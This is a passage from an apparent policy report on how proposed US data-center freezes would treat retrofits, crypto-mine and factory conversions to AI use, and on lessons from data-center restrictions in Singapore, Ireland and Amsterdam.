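Commercial owners rarely publish the dates, costs and results of a retrofit. A better-documented example is Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which shut down its Titan supercomputer in August 2019 and used the space for a successor, Frontier. On the TOP500 list, which ranks supercomputers on a 64-bit test, Titan performed 17.6 × 10^15 operations a second on 8.2 MW. Frontier's first result, in 2022, was 1.1 × 10^18 operations a second on 21 MW. Frontier delivered 24 times the performance per watt, a gain of about 40 percent a year over the decade between the two machines.

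The same project shows why a retrofit can be slow. Oak Ridge had to provide more power and cooling for Frontier, which passed 10^18 operations a second almost three years after Titan was shut down. A company with chips on order would move faster than a public laboratory, which buys on a long schedule, but changing over a hall could still take more than a few weeks.

### Turning ordinary cloud halls over to AI

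Halls that do little AI work today may be the larger reserve. Song and colleagues put US data-center capacity at 53.7 GW in 2024, probably measured as facility power. Worldwide, companies' own server rooms used a quarter of data-center electricity, colocation sites about 35 percent and the big cloud companies 40 percent. Company server rooms are mostly too small and scattered to be worth refitting for frontier training. If US capacity divides in the same proportions as worldwide electricity use, cloud and colocation sites had about 40 GW. AI was probably using around 10 GW of that, judging by how fast the stock of chips grew in 2025, which leaves roughly 30 GW for ordinary computing.

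Only some of the 30 GW could change use, because people still need the email, banking and shopping systems that run there. If owners freed a third of it, they would have 10 GW of facility power, less than a fifth of the 55 GW of data centers now under construction. The United States had about 22 GW of AI capacity at the end of 2025, assuming its share of the 30 GW world total in Epoch AI's *AI energy use* matches its 72 percent share of AI chips. Adding 10 GW then would have raised US AI capacity by about 45 percent, equal to less than three months of growth at the old pace. Converting all 30 GW would have equaled about six months of growth. US AI capacity has grown since, so the same conversion would now add proportionally less.

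Owners have several ways to make room:

- New servers can do the work of several old ones, so the same cloud services could run on less power.
- Some work can move to data centers abroad, although Song and colleagues note that privacy rules and communication delays rule this out for some of it.
- Customers can pay more, or give up services they value least.

Prices would probably limit how far this went. Song and colleagues report an estimate, inferred from cloud prices, that interruptible work, including the early stages of training, was worth less than a tenth as much per unit of electricity as on-demand work with guaranteed service. A cloud company would therefore lose money by evicting its ordinary customers for a typical training job. A frontier developer would have to pay far more than the usual price for interruptible work, as Anthropic already does for some short-term capacity.

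### What a ban on upgrades would close off

Designs A and B would allow any of these retrofits that needed no new permit or grid approval. Design C would allow new servers, but officials might count pipes, pumps and heavier circuits as construction. In that case, owners of liquid-cooled halls would keep the gain from new chips, but owners of ordinary cloud halls mostly would not.

Design D would freeze the hardware in AI halls, so an owner could not replace H100s with Blackwells or Blackwells with Rubins. Computing power in these halls would eventually fall, because chips wear out and manufacturers stop making old models. Google's engineers assume a six-year life for a TPU when they calculate its emissions. Better software could still raise output in the meantime. At low speeds, Rubin produced almost three times as much text per megawatt as Blackwell did in 2025 results, and about twice as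 much as Blackwell did in July 2026 results, although the later comparison used an updated Blackwell.

The federal bill's equipment test, triggered by 20-kilowatt racks or liquid cooling, would apply to any large site with Blackwell or Rubin racks. It would not cover a large cloud hall with air cooling and 10-kilowatt racks, so the owner could keep replacing servers there, some of them with AI servers. An eight-GPU H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts and the air-cooled Blackwell equivalent about 14, so a rack with one of either server would stay under the limit. A hall with 100 MW of IT power could hold about 56,000 Blackwell GPUs this way, about as many as it could hold in 72-GPU racks, though with slower links between servers.

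Officials might treat installing the GPUs as building an AI data center. If they did not, each large cloud hall would get one generation of AI hardware before the bill's use test barred further upgrades. Eight Rubin GPUs at 1.8 kilowatts each use 14.4 kilowatts before counting the rest of the server, so they would probably exceed the limit, but an owner could install fewer GPUs in each rack.

Swapping denser chips into an existing hall would be hard to detect. Satellite images can reveal foundations and new roofs, but a truck delivering AI servers looks like any other delivery truck. The Energy Department would have to rely on inspections or on changes in a site's power use.

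## Case reports of crypto mines and factories turned into AI data centers

Bitcoin mines also draw a lot of power, and their owners have good reason to switch to AI. TeraWulf, a mining company with a large site in western New York, got 83 percent of its revenue from AI tenants' rent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 14 percent a year earlier (The Block, *TeraWulf's bitcoin mining revenue falls 69% as HPC leasing surges*, 2026). It collected $63 million in rent on about 102 MW of IT power, compared with $43 million from 245 MW of mining a year earlier. AI brings in roughly two to three times as much revenue per megawatt drawn from the grid.

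### What a mine has and what it lacks

A bitcoin mine is a warehouse or a yard of shipping containers full of chips that guess numbers. The owner of the first machine to find a number that passes the bitcoin network's test earns new bitcoin. Mining chips can do only this calculation, so an owner who converts a mine to AI has to sell or scrap them. The mining company IREN wrote off $639 million in the year to June 2026, mostly because it was removing mining machines (IREN, 2026).

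AI developers want crypto mines for their grid connections. A large mine already has a working substation, a utility contract and land to build on, which can save a developer years of waiting for a new connection.

A mine has little else that an AI developer needs. Its fans cool the machines with outside air, which cannot cool dense AI racks. The buildings are often little more than sheds. Mining requires sending little data, so many sites have no high-capacity fiber. Mines also rarely have backup power. A resident quoted in WKBW's *North Tonawanda approves one-year moratorium extension amid AI facility concerns* pointed out that a miner can resume after losing power for a minute, while an outage can ruin days of AI computing.

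She probably overstated the damage to a training run, because developers regularly save copies of the model and can restart from the latest one. But at the $1.84 an hour that Ibarra and colleagues estimate for a Blackwell GPU, 100,000 idle GPUs still cost $184,000 an hour.

### From mine to AI hall

A conversion usually starts with the power contract. Many mines pay less for electricity because they agree to shut down when the grid is short of power. An AI tenant rarely wants that arrangement, so the owner has to negotiate for steadier power or add batteries and generators.

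Crews then remove the mining machines and usually put up a new building. The mining company DigiHost, now called Digi Power X, presented a typical plan to planners in North Tonawanda, New York, in June. WBEN's *DigiHost presents plans to transition to AI data center in North Tonawanda* (2026) reports that the company had already removed many of its containers and wanted to replace them with a two-story, 80,000-square-foot building. The company would also install sealed cooling loops, 20 large fans and emergency diesel generators. It would keep mainly the land and the power supply from the old mine.

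Some conversions also need more electrical equipment outside the hall. Galaxy Digital is converting its Helios mine in West Texas, and the second phase includes two new buildings and a substation, according to the company's *Galaxy Announces Third Quarter 2026 Financial Results* (2026). After the building work, the owner connects the fiber and tests the power and cooling, and the owner or the tenant installs the GPUs.

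Little of the old mine survives a conversion, so reusing one saves years of waiting for power but not much money. TeraWulf (2026) expects to spend $8 million to $10 million per megawatt of IT power on its New York halls. Blockworks' *Galaxy posts $505M profit as trading and asset gains surge* (2025) gives a budget of $1.7 billion for the 133 MW of IT power in Galaxy's first phase, or about $12.8 million per megawatt. None of these figures appears to include the GPUs. Developers commonly quote $10 million to $15 million per megawatt for a new data center without its computers.

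In one conversion, IREN will install air-cooled Blackwell GPUs in 60 MW of existing halls at its crypto mine in Childress, Texas, and use them to supply Nvidia with computing under a five-year contract. IREN (2026) announced the deal in May and expects the GPUs to start running in early 2027. The conversion is close to a simple swap of machines because air-cooled GPUs need much less new plumbing than liquid-cooled ones.

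### Four conversions on record

Company filings are the best public records of how these projects went. Core Scientific, Galaxy, IREN and TeraWulf have each delivered some AI capacity at former or current mines.

| Site and main tenant | IT power contracted | Delivered by September 30, 2026 | Next deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific, five campuses, CoreWeave | 590 MW | 485 MW | Remainder by early 2027 |
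| Galaxy, Helios first phase, CoreWeave | 133 MW | 133 MW | Second phase from spring 2027 |
| IREN, Childress, Microsoft | 200 MW | 50 MW | January or February 2027 |
| TeraWulf, Lake Mariner, Fluidstack and Core42 | 440 MW | 102 MW | Late 2026 and early 2027 |

(Core Scientific's filings describe "billing" capacity, which is probably IT power. Fluidstack and Core42 are cloud companies.)

Core Scientific has gone furthest in converting its crypto mines to AI data centers. It signed its first lease with CoreWeave in June 2024 and was billing for 120 MW at the start of 2026, about 18 months later. Billing capacity then grew faster, reaching 225 MW at the end of March and 395 MW at the end of June (Core Scientific, 2026), and 485 MW at the end of September. The company plans to stop mining by the end of the year, according to MarketBeat's *What Core Scientific (CORZ) Said on Its Q3 Earnings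 Call*. It has also leased about 530 MW across five sites to the chipmaker AMD. This capacity costs $11 million to $12 million per megawatt to build, and half of it should open in 2027 and the rest during 2028.

Galaxy leased Helios to CoreWeave in spring 2025 and delivered the first phase on schedule by the end of June 2026. This took a little over a year, about as long as building an ordinary large data center. The phase's gross power was 200 MW, according to Galaxy Digital's *Galaxy Announces Second Quarter 2026 Financial Results* (2026), and a third of it went to cooling, losses and reserve.

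IREN and TeraWulf both ran late. IREN delivered the first of Microsoft's four 50 MW halls in August and had promised the other three by the end of the year. Its co-chief executive, Daniel Roberts, now expects to meet the company's revenue target in January, or possibly at the end of February, because the customer asked for a design change and suppliers were slow (Kollmann, *IREN Stock Pops After Q1 AI Cloud Revenue Nearly Triples*). *IREN Stock Rebounds 23% From 52-Week Low* (IBTimes AU, 2026) describes the change as a network upgrade that Microsoft wanted.

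In November 2025, TeraWulf (2025) expected to deliver its Fluidstack leases in phases through 2026. The last building will now start opening in early 2027, although the company says it is keeping to its guidance. If a ban on all building work began in January 2027, the two companies would lose several halls because of these delays.

These cases probably make conversion look easier than it is. All four companies are publicly traded and tell investors about every lease, but a miner that looks for an AI tenant and fails to find one has no reason to announce it. Even Galaxy has another 830 MW of approved power at Helios with no tenant. It could have signed one over the summer but reconsidered the terms because power was getting scarcer and demand from AI companies was growing, according to The Block's *Galaxy Digital swings to $323 million quarterly profit* (2026). A freeze would presumably make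 that power even more valuable.

### A Memphis factory and Meta's tents

xAI took over a factory instead of a mine. In 2024 it moved into a closed Electrolux appliance plant in Memphis, Tennessee, and had the first 100,000 GPUs of its Colossus supercomputer running within 122 days. It doubled the number in another 92 days. The building gave xAI a roof and a floor but very little electricity, since the site could draw only about 8 MW from the grid at first. With their share of the servers, 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW.

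xAI made up the difference with rented gas turbines on trailers, plus batteries. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal company that supplies the region's power, approved 150 MW for the site in November 2024. By spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, had counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs, with a combined capacity of about 420 MW. xAI argued that it didn't need a permit for portable turbines that stayed less than a year. The county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025, about a year after the first ones arrived.

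Colossus remains the best evidence that a rich developer can avoid both new construction and the grid queue. But the case is unusual because xAI had secured the GPUs, the city's leaders welcomed the project, and local regulators let the turbines run before ruling on them. Some of those conditions would be missing if officials were trying to enforce a freeze. A rule that held back air permits, as Texas did in the fall, would have left most of the Memphis factory without power if regulators had applied it to portable turbines.

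In 2025 Meta began putting servers in large weatherproof tents at its campus in New Albany, Ohio, to avoid waiting for permanent halls. SemiAnalysis reported in July 2025 that Meta was using factory-made power and cooling modules and had left out diesel generators, evidently accepting some risk of interruption in return for an earlier start. Tents shorten the building stage of construction, but they still need cooling equipment and a large power supply, and they don't speed up the grid connection.

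Former industrial land can be useful for data centers even when the factory is gone. A developer wants to build a 300 MW data center on the site of the old Tonawanda Coke plant near Buffalo. In August the Town of Tonawanda adopted a moratorium on data centers of 20 MW or more, and the town supervisor said this was the only application the town had received (BTPM's *Tonawanda Town Board passes data center moratorium* (2026)). Lansing, in central New York, considered a year-long moratorium while TeraWulf was planning an AI data center at a closed power station there. The town board unanimously dropped the idea, according to Tompkins Weekly's *Town of Lansing drops proposed moratorium on large-scale development*.

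### How much mining capacity is left

The US Energy Information Administration identified 137 crypto-mining facilities in early 2024. It found power figures for 101 of them, which together could draw about 10.3 GW. This figure is closest to facility power, but mines use so little power for cooling that their IT power is nearly as high. The count is almost three years old, and mines have opened and closed since.

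Leases and contracts already cover about a third of the 10.3 GW. The 1.36 GW in the table above, Core Scientific's AMD leases, IREN's Nvidia contract and roughly 390 MW in the rest of CoreWeave's Helios lease add up to about 2.3 GW of IT power, or 2.8 to 3.5 GW of facility power with cooling and other loads. The four companies had delivered 770 MW of IT power by the end of September, which is 0.9 to 1.2 GW of facility power, or about a tenth of the 10.3 GW.

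Both shares are rough. Leaving out other miners with AI leases, such as Cipher and Riot, pushes them down. Counting all of the leased power against the old mining capacity pushes them up, because some AI halls need more power than the mine ever used. Lake Mariner, for example, had about 268 MW running in September 2025, nearly all of it for mining, and its AI halls will need more than 500 MW.

Mining companies' pipelines are a poor guide to how much mining capacity could be converted to AI. Galaxy advertises more than 5.7 GW, but two of its newest Texas sites, which together have about 1.6 GW, still have to go through ERCOT's connection process. Hut 8 has 1,330 MW of utility capacity under construction at two campuses built for AI (Hut 8, 2026). TeraWulf will build three new data centers in Kentucky for Anthropic, which has leased about 401 MW of IT power there, with the first deliveries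 in late 2027. A construction freeze would apply to these projects as it would to any other.

By the Energy Information Administration's count, about 7 GW of crypto-mining capacity remains without an AI lease. That is about 13 percent of the 55 GW of data centers under construction in late 2026. Converting all of it would add about a third to the 22 GW of US AI capacity at the end of 2025, equal to about two months of growth in training compute at the earlier pace of fivefold a year. Some mines will never be suitable because they are small, far from fiber or dependent on cheap power that the utility can cut off. If half of the 7 GW is usable, the gain is closer to one month.

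Most individual mines are also too small for a frontier training run. The 101 facilities with known capacity averaged about 100 MW each. After allowing for cooling, that is enough to power 37,000 to 46,000 Blackwell GPUs, well below the 100,000 or more that Fithian guessed for GPT-6 Astra. Small mines could still help indirectly if a developer ran its customers' work in several of them and kept its biggest site for training.

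### What happened at North Tonawanda

*Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1* (2026), a blog post by the cooling-system company Iceotope, reports that North Tonawanda blocked the conversion of a crypto mine into an AI data center. Local records and news reports support this, but the city never rejected the plan.

In July 2024 the North Tonawanda city council passed a two-year moratorium on cryptocurrency mining and data processing centers (North Tonawanda Common Council's *Local Law 2024-2 to Adopt a Two-Year Moratorium on Cryptocurrency Mining* (2024)). The DigiHost mine, which had opened in 2022 in a former power plant, kept running. When the company presented its AI plan on June 8, 2026, the planners tabled it and sent it to the county for comment. Residents argued that the AI hall would be an expansion, which the moratorium barred, and that the city had zoned the site for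 bitcoin mining only.

The following week, the council extended the moratorium for a year. County planners then took the project off their agenda because the moratorium prevented any review, according to CNHI. The extension includes an "extraordinary hardship" provision that would let the company apply for an exception (WBEN's *North Tonawanda Extends Moratorium on Data Centers*).

Mayor Austin Tylec called the site "more or less grandfathered in". That status protected the mine, but the new building still needed the city's approval. The right to run an existing mine may not include the right to run an AI data center on the same land.

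Digi Power X (2026) still plans to start converting its New York sites in the third and fourth quarters of 2027, after the extension runs out. Meanwhile it is building a 15 MW AI data center in Columbiana, Alabama, for the chipmaker Cerebras, which should get access on December 15. Another 25 MW there could follow in March. The moratorium has therefore delayed the company at one small site while its AI business grows in Alabama.

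### Which freezes would catch a conversion

How a freeze treats a conversion depends mostly on whether the owner needs a new building or new permits.

| Type of conversion | A. No new approvals | B. No new starts | C. All building stops | D. Building and upgrades both stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New hall on a mine's land, approved but not begun | Allowed | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| New hall under construction | Allowed | Allowed | Stopped | Stopped |
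| GPUs in the mine's existing buildings | Allowed if no permit is needed | Probably allowed | Allowed if only machines change | Stopped if the mine counts as a data center |
| Empty factory with new turbines | Stopped without an air permit | Probably stopped | Stopped | Stopped |

Most conversions so far are like those in the first two rows, and design C would stop nearly all of them. IREN's Nvidia contract is the best example of the kind in the third row, but it covers only 60 MW.

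New York's order would not affect Lake Mariner's unfinished halls if they already have their state permits. It could delay TeraWulf's plan for the closed power station at Lansing. According to TeraWulf (2026), that site could support up to 320 MW of IT power but still needed permits in February.

The federal bill would cover some mines before they ran any AI. Some large mines already cool their machines in tanks of fluid, and liquid cooling at a site of more than 20 MW meets the bill's equipment test. Owners of those mines could keep mining but couldn't upgrade. An air-cooled mine with low-power racks wouldn't meet that test, so its owner might try to install air-cooled GPUs a few racks at a time, as the owner of an ordinary cloud hall could.

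## Singapore, Dublin and Amsterdam as natural experiments

North Tonawanda's moratorium affected one company at one small site. Singapore, Ireland and Amsterdam have restricted data centers across whole markets for years, so they are a better guide to how total growth changes when a government stops approving new ones.

In a natural experiment, a rule applies in one place but not in a similar one, without a researcher having arranged it, so comparing the two gives an estimate of the rule's effect. Singapore, Dublin and Amsterdam fit this description poorly. Each government acted because data centers were taking up land or grid capacity too quickly, and a full grid slows construction with or without a rule. That can make a freeze look more effective than it was. The AI boom that began in late 2022 can make a freeze look less effective, because it raised demand while the limits applied.

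### Singapore

The Economic Development Board (EDB) dates Singapore's pause to 2019, when the government informed the industry. Officials confirmed it at the end of 2020 in a joint statement that the trade publication Data Center Dynamics called terse. The pause resembled design A, a stop on new approvals. Companies could still build facilities that the government had already authorized, Data Center Dynamics reports, and Data Centre Magazine's *Singapore invites applications for new data centres* adds that some expansions were also completed.

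The end of the pause is harder to date. Data Center Dynamics gives January 2022. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Building Green Data Centres* (2022) cites a minister's statement of March 4, 2022, that the government intended to lift it. The government opened a pilot call for applications that July and chose the winners in July 2023. A developer without approval in 2019 therefore waited about four years, which is also how long the moratorium lasted according to the property news site Mingtiandi.

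Singapore then rationed new capacity. EDB's *Four data centre proposals selected* (2023) reports that the government received more than 20 proposals and awarded about 80 MW to four operators, including Microsoft and a consortium of AirTrunk and ByteDance. The board planned to allocate more within 12 to 18 months, by January 2025 at the latest, but the second call ran until March 2026. It released 200 MW, with conditions on green energy and efficiency, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The two calls add up to 280 MW in the seven years since the pause began. The board didn't specify whether its 80 MW was IT or facility power, but the difference is tiny next to the 38 GW of IT power that SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add in 2027 alone.

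Singapore's capacity kept growing despite the pause. Officials put it at about 1 GW around the end of the pause and at more than 1.4 GW in a May 2024 roadmap. Both figures are probably for IT power, but they may not cover the same sites, so the 40 percent gain is approximate. The winners of the 2023 awards could hardly have built anything by then, so most of the increase must have come from projects that the government had already authorized or had exempted.

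There is no good way to tell how much more Singapore would have built without the pause, but the pilot call gives a rough idea of the demand the government turned away. If the 20-odd proposals were on average as large as the awards, about 20 MW each, applicants wanted at least 400 MW and got about a fifth of that. But some applicants probably asked for more than they needed, and other companies may not have bothered to apply.

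### How much of Johor's growth was Singapore's?

Singapore's freeze is the usual example of one that merely moved construction, in this case to Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait. *Singapore Announces Data Center Capacity Allocation Call*, a law-firm article on JD Supra, attributes global tech firms' interest in places like Johor to Singapore's scarce land, strict planning controls and environmental rules. By 2024 the market-research firm DC Byte counted about 1.6 GW of data-center capacity in Johor, probably measured as IT power, up from almost nothing in 2019. The total included sites that were only committed or planned.

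Some of this was certainly spillover. Singapore encouraged it through its selection criteria, since the Economic Development Board praised the winning proposals for linking with offshore data centers "to complement Singapore's capacity". A company could keep computers in Singapore if they needed to be near customers there and put the rest in Johor or on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam.

But Johor's pipeline was about five times as large as the roughly 320 MW that the pilot call turned away on the calculation above, so the pause alone probably can't account for it. Johor also has much more land, and building in Singapore cost $14.53 per watt in 2025, second only to Tokyo. Johor's boom also sped up after Singapore had officially lifted the pause, when companies everywhere were looking for sites to run AI. It seems that Singapore's limits moved much of the region's capacity across the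 strait to Johor, while the total depended on AI demand.

Opposition can also develop in places that take in displaced projects. *The great data centre slowdown has begun*, a November 2026 opinion piece in The Straits Times, reports that residents of Johor and Batam have begun to push back against data centers.

### Dublin and the Irish grid

Ireland acted through its grid. On November 23, 2021, after advice from the national grid operator, EirGrid, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU) told the companies that run the network to assess every new data-center connection against four criteria. According to the Oireachtas (2024), Ireland's parliament, these were:

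- whether the site is in a part of the country where the grid is constrained;
- whether the data center can bring its own generators or storage to match its demand;
- whether it can cut its use of grid power on request by switching to those generators;
- whether it can cut its consumption on request without them.

By March 2024, the only region that EirGrid had identified as constrained was greater Dublin.

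The government says this "did not constitute a moratorium", but the law firm William Fry argues that the criteria were so onerous that they amounted to a de facto moratorium on connections. In practice, a developer near Dublin without its own power plant had little chance of a new connection, which is close to a regional version of design A.

Data centers that already had contracts kept them. The trade publication Capacity Media reported that the rules applied to unsigned contracts for new grid connections. Metered electricity data from Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) show how much that exemption mattered.

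| Year | Data centers' metered electricity, Ireland (GWh) | Share of all metered electricity | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,490 | 9 percent | 14 percent |
| 2020 | 3,030 | 11 percent | 22 percent |
| 2021 (limits begin in November) | 4,012 | 14 percent | 32 percent |
| 2022 | 5,273 | 18 percent | 31 percent |
| 2023 | 6,339 | 21 percent | 20 percent |
| 2024 | 6,973 | 22 percent | 10 percent |
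| 2025 | 7,663 | 23 percent | 10 percent |

Irish data centers' electricity consumption rose 91 percent in the four years after the limits began, from an average of about 460 MW of facility power to 875 MW. All other customers together increased their use by only 3 percent, so data centers accounted for four-fifths of the growth in the country's electricity consumption.

The quarterly figures show more clearly when growth slowed. Between the last quarter of 2021 and the last quarter of 2022, consumption rose 36 percent, faster than in any full calendar year in the series, which begins in 2015. Over the next three years, fourth-quarter consumption grew by 14, 10 and 9 percent. If the limits caused the slowdown, their effect took more than a year to appear.

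Irish data-center consumption kept rising in 2022 because existing data centers used more power and new ones joined the grid, according to Echo Live's *Data centres increased electricity consumption by 30% in 2022*. Operators normally reserve more grid capacity than they need on opening day, then fill the building over several years. The CRU cites an EirGrid forecast, based only on demand already under contract, that data-center consumption will reach 14.6 TWh in 2034, nearly twice the amount measured in 2025.

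EirGrid's forecast may be too high. It put Irish data centers' 2025 electricity use at 9.4 TWh, while the Central Statistics Office measured 7.7. But the office may miss some data centers, because it identifies them partly by searching for operators' names, and EirGrid may define the sector more broadly. Even so, the signed contracts are not expected to run out soon.

### What Ireland would have built anyway

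The estimate of how much growth the Irish limits prevented depends almost entirely on the baseline. Data-center electricity consumption grew about 22 percent a year from 2015 to 2021. At that rate it would have reached 8,800 GWh in 2025, and actual consumption was 13 percent lower. That puts Ireland about eight months behind its old trend after four years of limits.

A baseline of 2019 to 2021, when growth averaged 27 percent, gives a shortfall of 26 percent and a lag of 15 months. A linear projection is also defensible, because a grid adds wires and substations in lumps and its growth does not compound. Consumption rose by an average of 460 GWh a year from 2015 to 2021, and the 2025 figure is 31 percent above that trend. The limits cannot plausibly have sped up construction, so this result shows only that extrapolation is weak evidence here.

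A comparison with a similar country might work better. The Netherlands is the obvious candidate, but it also restricted data centers during those years. Dutch data-center electricity use rose 37 percent between 2021 and 2024, half of Ireland's 74 percent increase. Frankfurt or London might be better controls, though London has had its own grid shortages. The decline in Irish growth to 10 percent a year is still the best evidence from the three places that a stop on approvals eventually slows a market, because it came about when one would expect, while AI was raising demand elsewhere.

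Nobody has traced the rejected Irish projects, so it is unclear where their demand went. Some developers could have gone to less congested parts of Ireland, and others to another European country. The 2021 criteria also allowed developers to provide their own power plants.

The commission has since turned that option into the main route. Its new policy, published on December 12, 2025, requires data centers to have nearby generation or storage that matches their maximum demand and supplies the electricity market. They must also meet at least 80 percent of their yearly demand from additional Irish renewable power. *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (The Irish Times, 2025) described this as an eventual requirement. Developers have six years after connecting to comply.

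Under EirGrid's *Data Centre Connection Offer Process and Policy Version 3* (2026), an application takes about seven and a half months if the generators already have their own connection offers, and up to 18 months if they don't. A data center of 10 megavolt-amperes (MVA) or more, roughly 10 megawatts, can't start up until its generators are ready. The rules are somewhat different below 10 MVA, and EirGrid forbids developers to split a large project to qualify for them. New York's order, with its 50 MW threshold, seems to leave that loophole open. Applications from before the new policy stay under the 2021 criteria. A court challenge to the policy was pending in May 2026, so Ireland's connection rules were still unsettled more than four years after the first limits.

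### Amsterdam

Amsterdam has stopped new data centers twice. In July 2019 the city and the neighboring municipality of Haarlemmermeer, which includes Schiphol airport, suspended new projects for about a year while they wrote rules. In December 2020 Amsterdam's council adopted a policy that confined data centers to four areas of the city, required them to use their waste heat, and capped growth at 67 MW a year, or 670 MVA by 2030.

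Amsterdam's cap was generous. According to the city government (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2026), data centers' contracted capacity in the city grew from 60 MW in 2010 to 150 MW in 2024, or about 6 MW a year, a tenth of what the cap allowed. The comparison is imperfect because a site's physical connection can be larger than its contract. The 150 MW also covers only the local network company, Liander, and data centers can connect directly to the national high-voltage grid. Still, growth would have had to speed up greatly before the cap limited it.

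Amsterdam tightened its data-center rules because the grid filled up. On October 18, 2023, the national grid operator, TenneT, announced that the province's high-voltage network was full. About three weeks later the council made a preparatory decision, a Dutch legal device that suspends applications while a new plan is prepared. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Kennisgeving Voorbereidingsbesluit datacenters* (2023), the official notice, applies it to the whole city. The city considered a new ceiling of 350 MVA in an early draft of its policy, but the version the council adopted in June 2025 leaves no room for growth. Under the principle of "no, unless", it bars new data centers and expansions with more than 2,000 square meters of floor and a connection above 5 MVA.

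Projects in the designated areas remain eligible if their developers applied, or began talks with the city, before December 28, 2023. Four projects qualify, according to NL Times' *Amsterdam not allowing any more data centers in the municipality* (2025). Techzine's *Amsterdam seeks control over data centers to ensure digital autonomy* mentions six under construction in the city. NL Times reports that the city will reconsider the stop in 2030, while the Dutch trade publication Computable gives 2035.

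The national government also restricted hyperscale sites, the very large data centers that a single company usually runs for itself. In 2022 it provisionally limited new ones above 10 hectares and 70 MW to two locations, in Groningen and Hollands Kroon, and it made the rule permanent on January 1, 2024. Existing sites and those that already had permission to build are exempt, according to Greenberg Traurig.

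### Did the Dutch limits slow anything?

Dutch data centers used 5,100 GWh in 2024, or 4.6 percent of the country's electricity. Statistics Netherlands' *Data centres consume 4.6 percent of the Netherlands' electricity* describes a slight slowdown in growth, from 58 percent between 2018 and 2021 to 37 percent between 2021 and 2024. But consumption rose by about 1,360 GWh in each period, although only the second had a growth cap and a national limit on hyperscale data centers.

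They did so with hardly any new large sites. About 45 data centers use more than 10 GWh a year each and account for roughly 90 percent of the total. Their number has stayed about the same in recent years, while their combined consumption rose 39 percent between 2021 and 2024. Operators filled halls they had already built, or installed machines there that use more power.

Dutch data-center floor space grew 23 percent in 2019, 8 percent in 2020 and only 2 percent a year in 2022 and 2023, according to the national industry association. From 2020 to 2023, floor space rose 9 percent while electricity use rose 41 percent. The two series cover different sets of data centers, which may explain part of the gap. These national figures differ from the Amsterdam city government's claim that growth in floor area roughly matches growth in electricity use.

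These figures are national. Data centers in the city of Amsterdam peaked at about 100 MW in 2024, while all Dutch data centers drew an average of about 580 MW. The wider Amsterdam region has about 71 percent of Dutch data-center floor space, but much of that is near Schiphol and outside the city limits, so a freeze by the city alone leaves most of the region's market untouched.

The local data can't isolate the effect of the later freeze either. The city's series ends in 2024, only about a year after the freeze began. TenneT had also already said the grid was full, so large customers can't expect new connections until about 2032. A developer who got a building permit in 2024 would have had no electricity for the building. Dutch ministers told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that grid congestion, limits on nitrogen pollution and stricter siting policy left little room to expand,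 and that most of the recently announced projects had begun years earlier.

The city reports that developers have submitted no new building plans since it adopted the 2020 policy, beyond the projects it already knew about. Scarce land and power are more likely reasons than the policy itself, since the cap still had hundreds of megavolt-amperes unused. Developers also had a good opportunity to file in the seven weeks between the preparatory decision and the December cutoff, as developers did in Texas. Only a handful of projects qualified, which makes sense if nobody could get a grid connection.

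Amsterdam's official case for the freeze relies on projections. A grid study from June 2024 modeled scenarios and found that limiting data-center growth could reduce the number of substations the city needs by three, saving about 21,000 square meters of land that it would rather use for housing. The study did not measure the effects of the earlier limits.

Consolidating servers in efficient data centers can fit more computing into the same power supply. The Dutch state closed 64 scattered computer rooms and moved their work into four modern data centers, which cut average power use from about 27 to 15 MW. Companies make a similar saving when they move their own servers into a shared data center, though the move appears in the statistics as data-center growth.

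### The three cases side by side

The table rates each comparison by how well it separates the effect of the limit from everything else that was happening.

| | Singapore | Ireland, mainly Dublin | Amsterdam and the Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Government pause on new data centers | Strict criteria for new grid connections | City halt, growth cap, second city halt; national limit on hyperscale sites |
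| Dates | 2019 to early 2022; first new awards in July 2023 | November 2021; new policy since December 2025 | 2019–20; cap from December 2020; second halt since November 2023; hyperscale limit since 2022 |
| What continued | Authorized projects and some expansions | Projects with signed connection contracts | Projects already in progress; under the second halt, those filed or in talks by late December 2023 |
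| Measured growth | From about 1,000 MW to over 1.4 GW by 2024, probably IT power | Electricity use up 91 percent, 2021–2025 | Dutch electricity use up 37 percent, 2021–2024 |
| Where demand went | Partly to Johor and Batam | Unknown | Possibly elsewhere in the region; hyperscale sites steered to two places |
| Strength of the comparison | Weak: two capacity figures and no control | Moderate: a long official series, but the baseline changes the answer | Very weak: the grid was full |

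All three are versions of design A. They stopped new approvals, or made them very hard to get, and let earlier commitments stand.

### What carries over to the United States

The clearest lesson is that limits can take years to stop growth. Irish consumption grew 36 percent in the first year of the limits and was still growing 9 percent a year in the fourth. That fits the estimate that additions under design A would run out in 2029 or 2030. It also suggests that US growth would taper off rather than stop abruptly, because operators would keep filling buildings after the last one opened.

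The Dutch record is relevant to what counts as a new data center, because 45 large sites raised their consumption by more than a third despite a stop on new sites. A federal freeze that left existing halls alone, as designs A to C would, could have the same result. The Sanders bill might prevent such growth because it also bans upgrading.

Reopening has been slow in all three places. Singapore's government controlled the reopening and released only 280 MW in two rounds. Developers there did not stockpile energy supplies during the freeze and then catch up quickly, which is what the LessWrong post opposing the Sanders bill predicts would happen in the US. Ireland reopened with conditions under which an application can take up to 18 months, and Amsterdam reopened with a cap that it later withdrew. Governments that have stopped data centers once seem to prefer to let them back in a few at a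 time. Congress might behave differently, since some of the richest companies in the world would press it to reopen quickly, but the federal bill also makes reopening depend on a long list of new rules.

### Where the comparison fails

A company that couldn't build in Singapore could build in Johor, less than an hour's drive away, and one that couldn't build in Amsterdam could try the next municipality. These restrictions were much more like a county moratorium in Ohio than a federal freeze. A federal freeze would push projects into other countries, which would have to absorb about 36 GW of facility power a year at the pace Rystad expects, and Johor's entire pipeline in 2024 would have covered a few weeks of that.

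Earlier bans also date from a time when data centers needed 10 to 25 MW, according to Gartner analyst Autumn Stanish in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026). Sites now reach 100 MW, and developers are planning some of several gigawatts. Ireland's entire data-center sector drew an average of 875 MW of facility power in 2025, less than the 946 MW of IT power at Colossus 2 alone.

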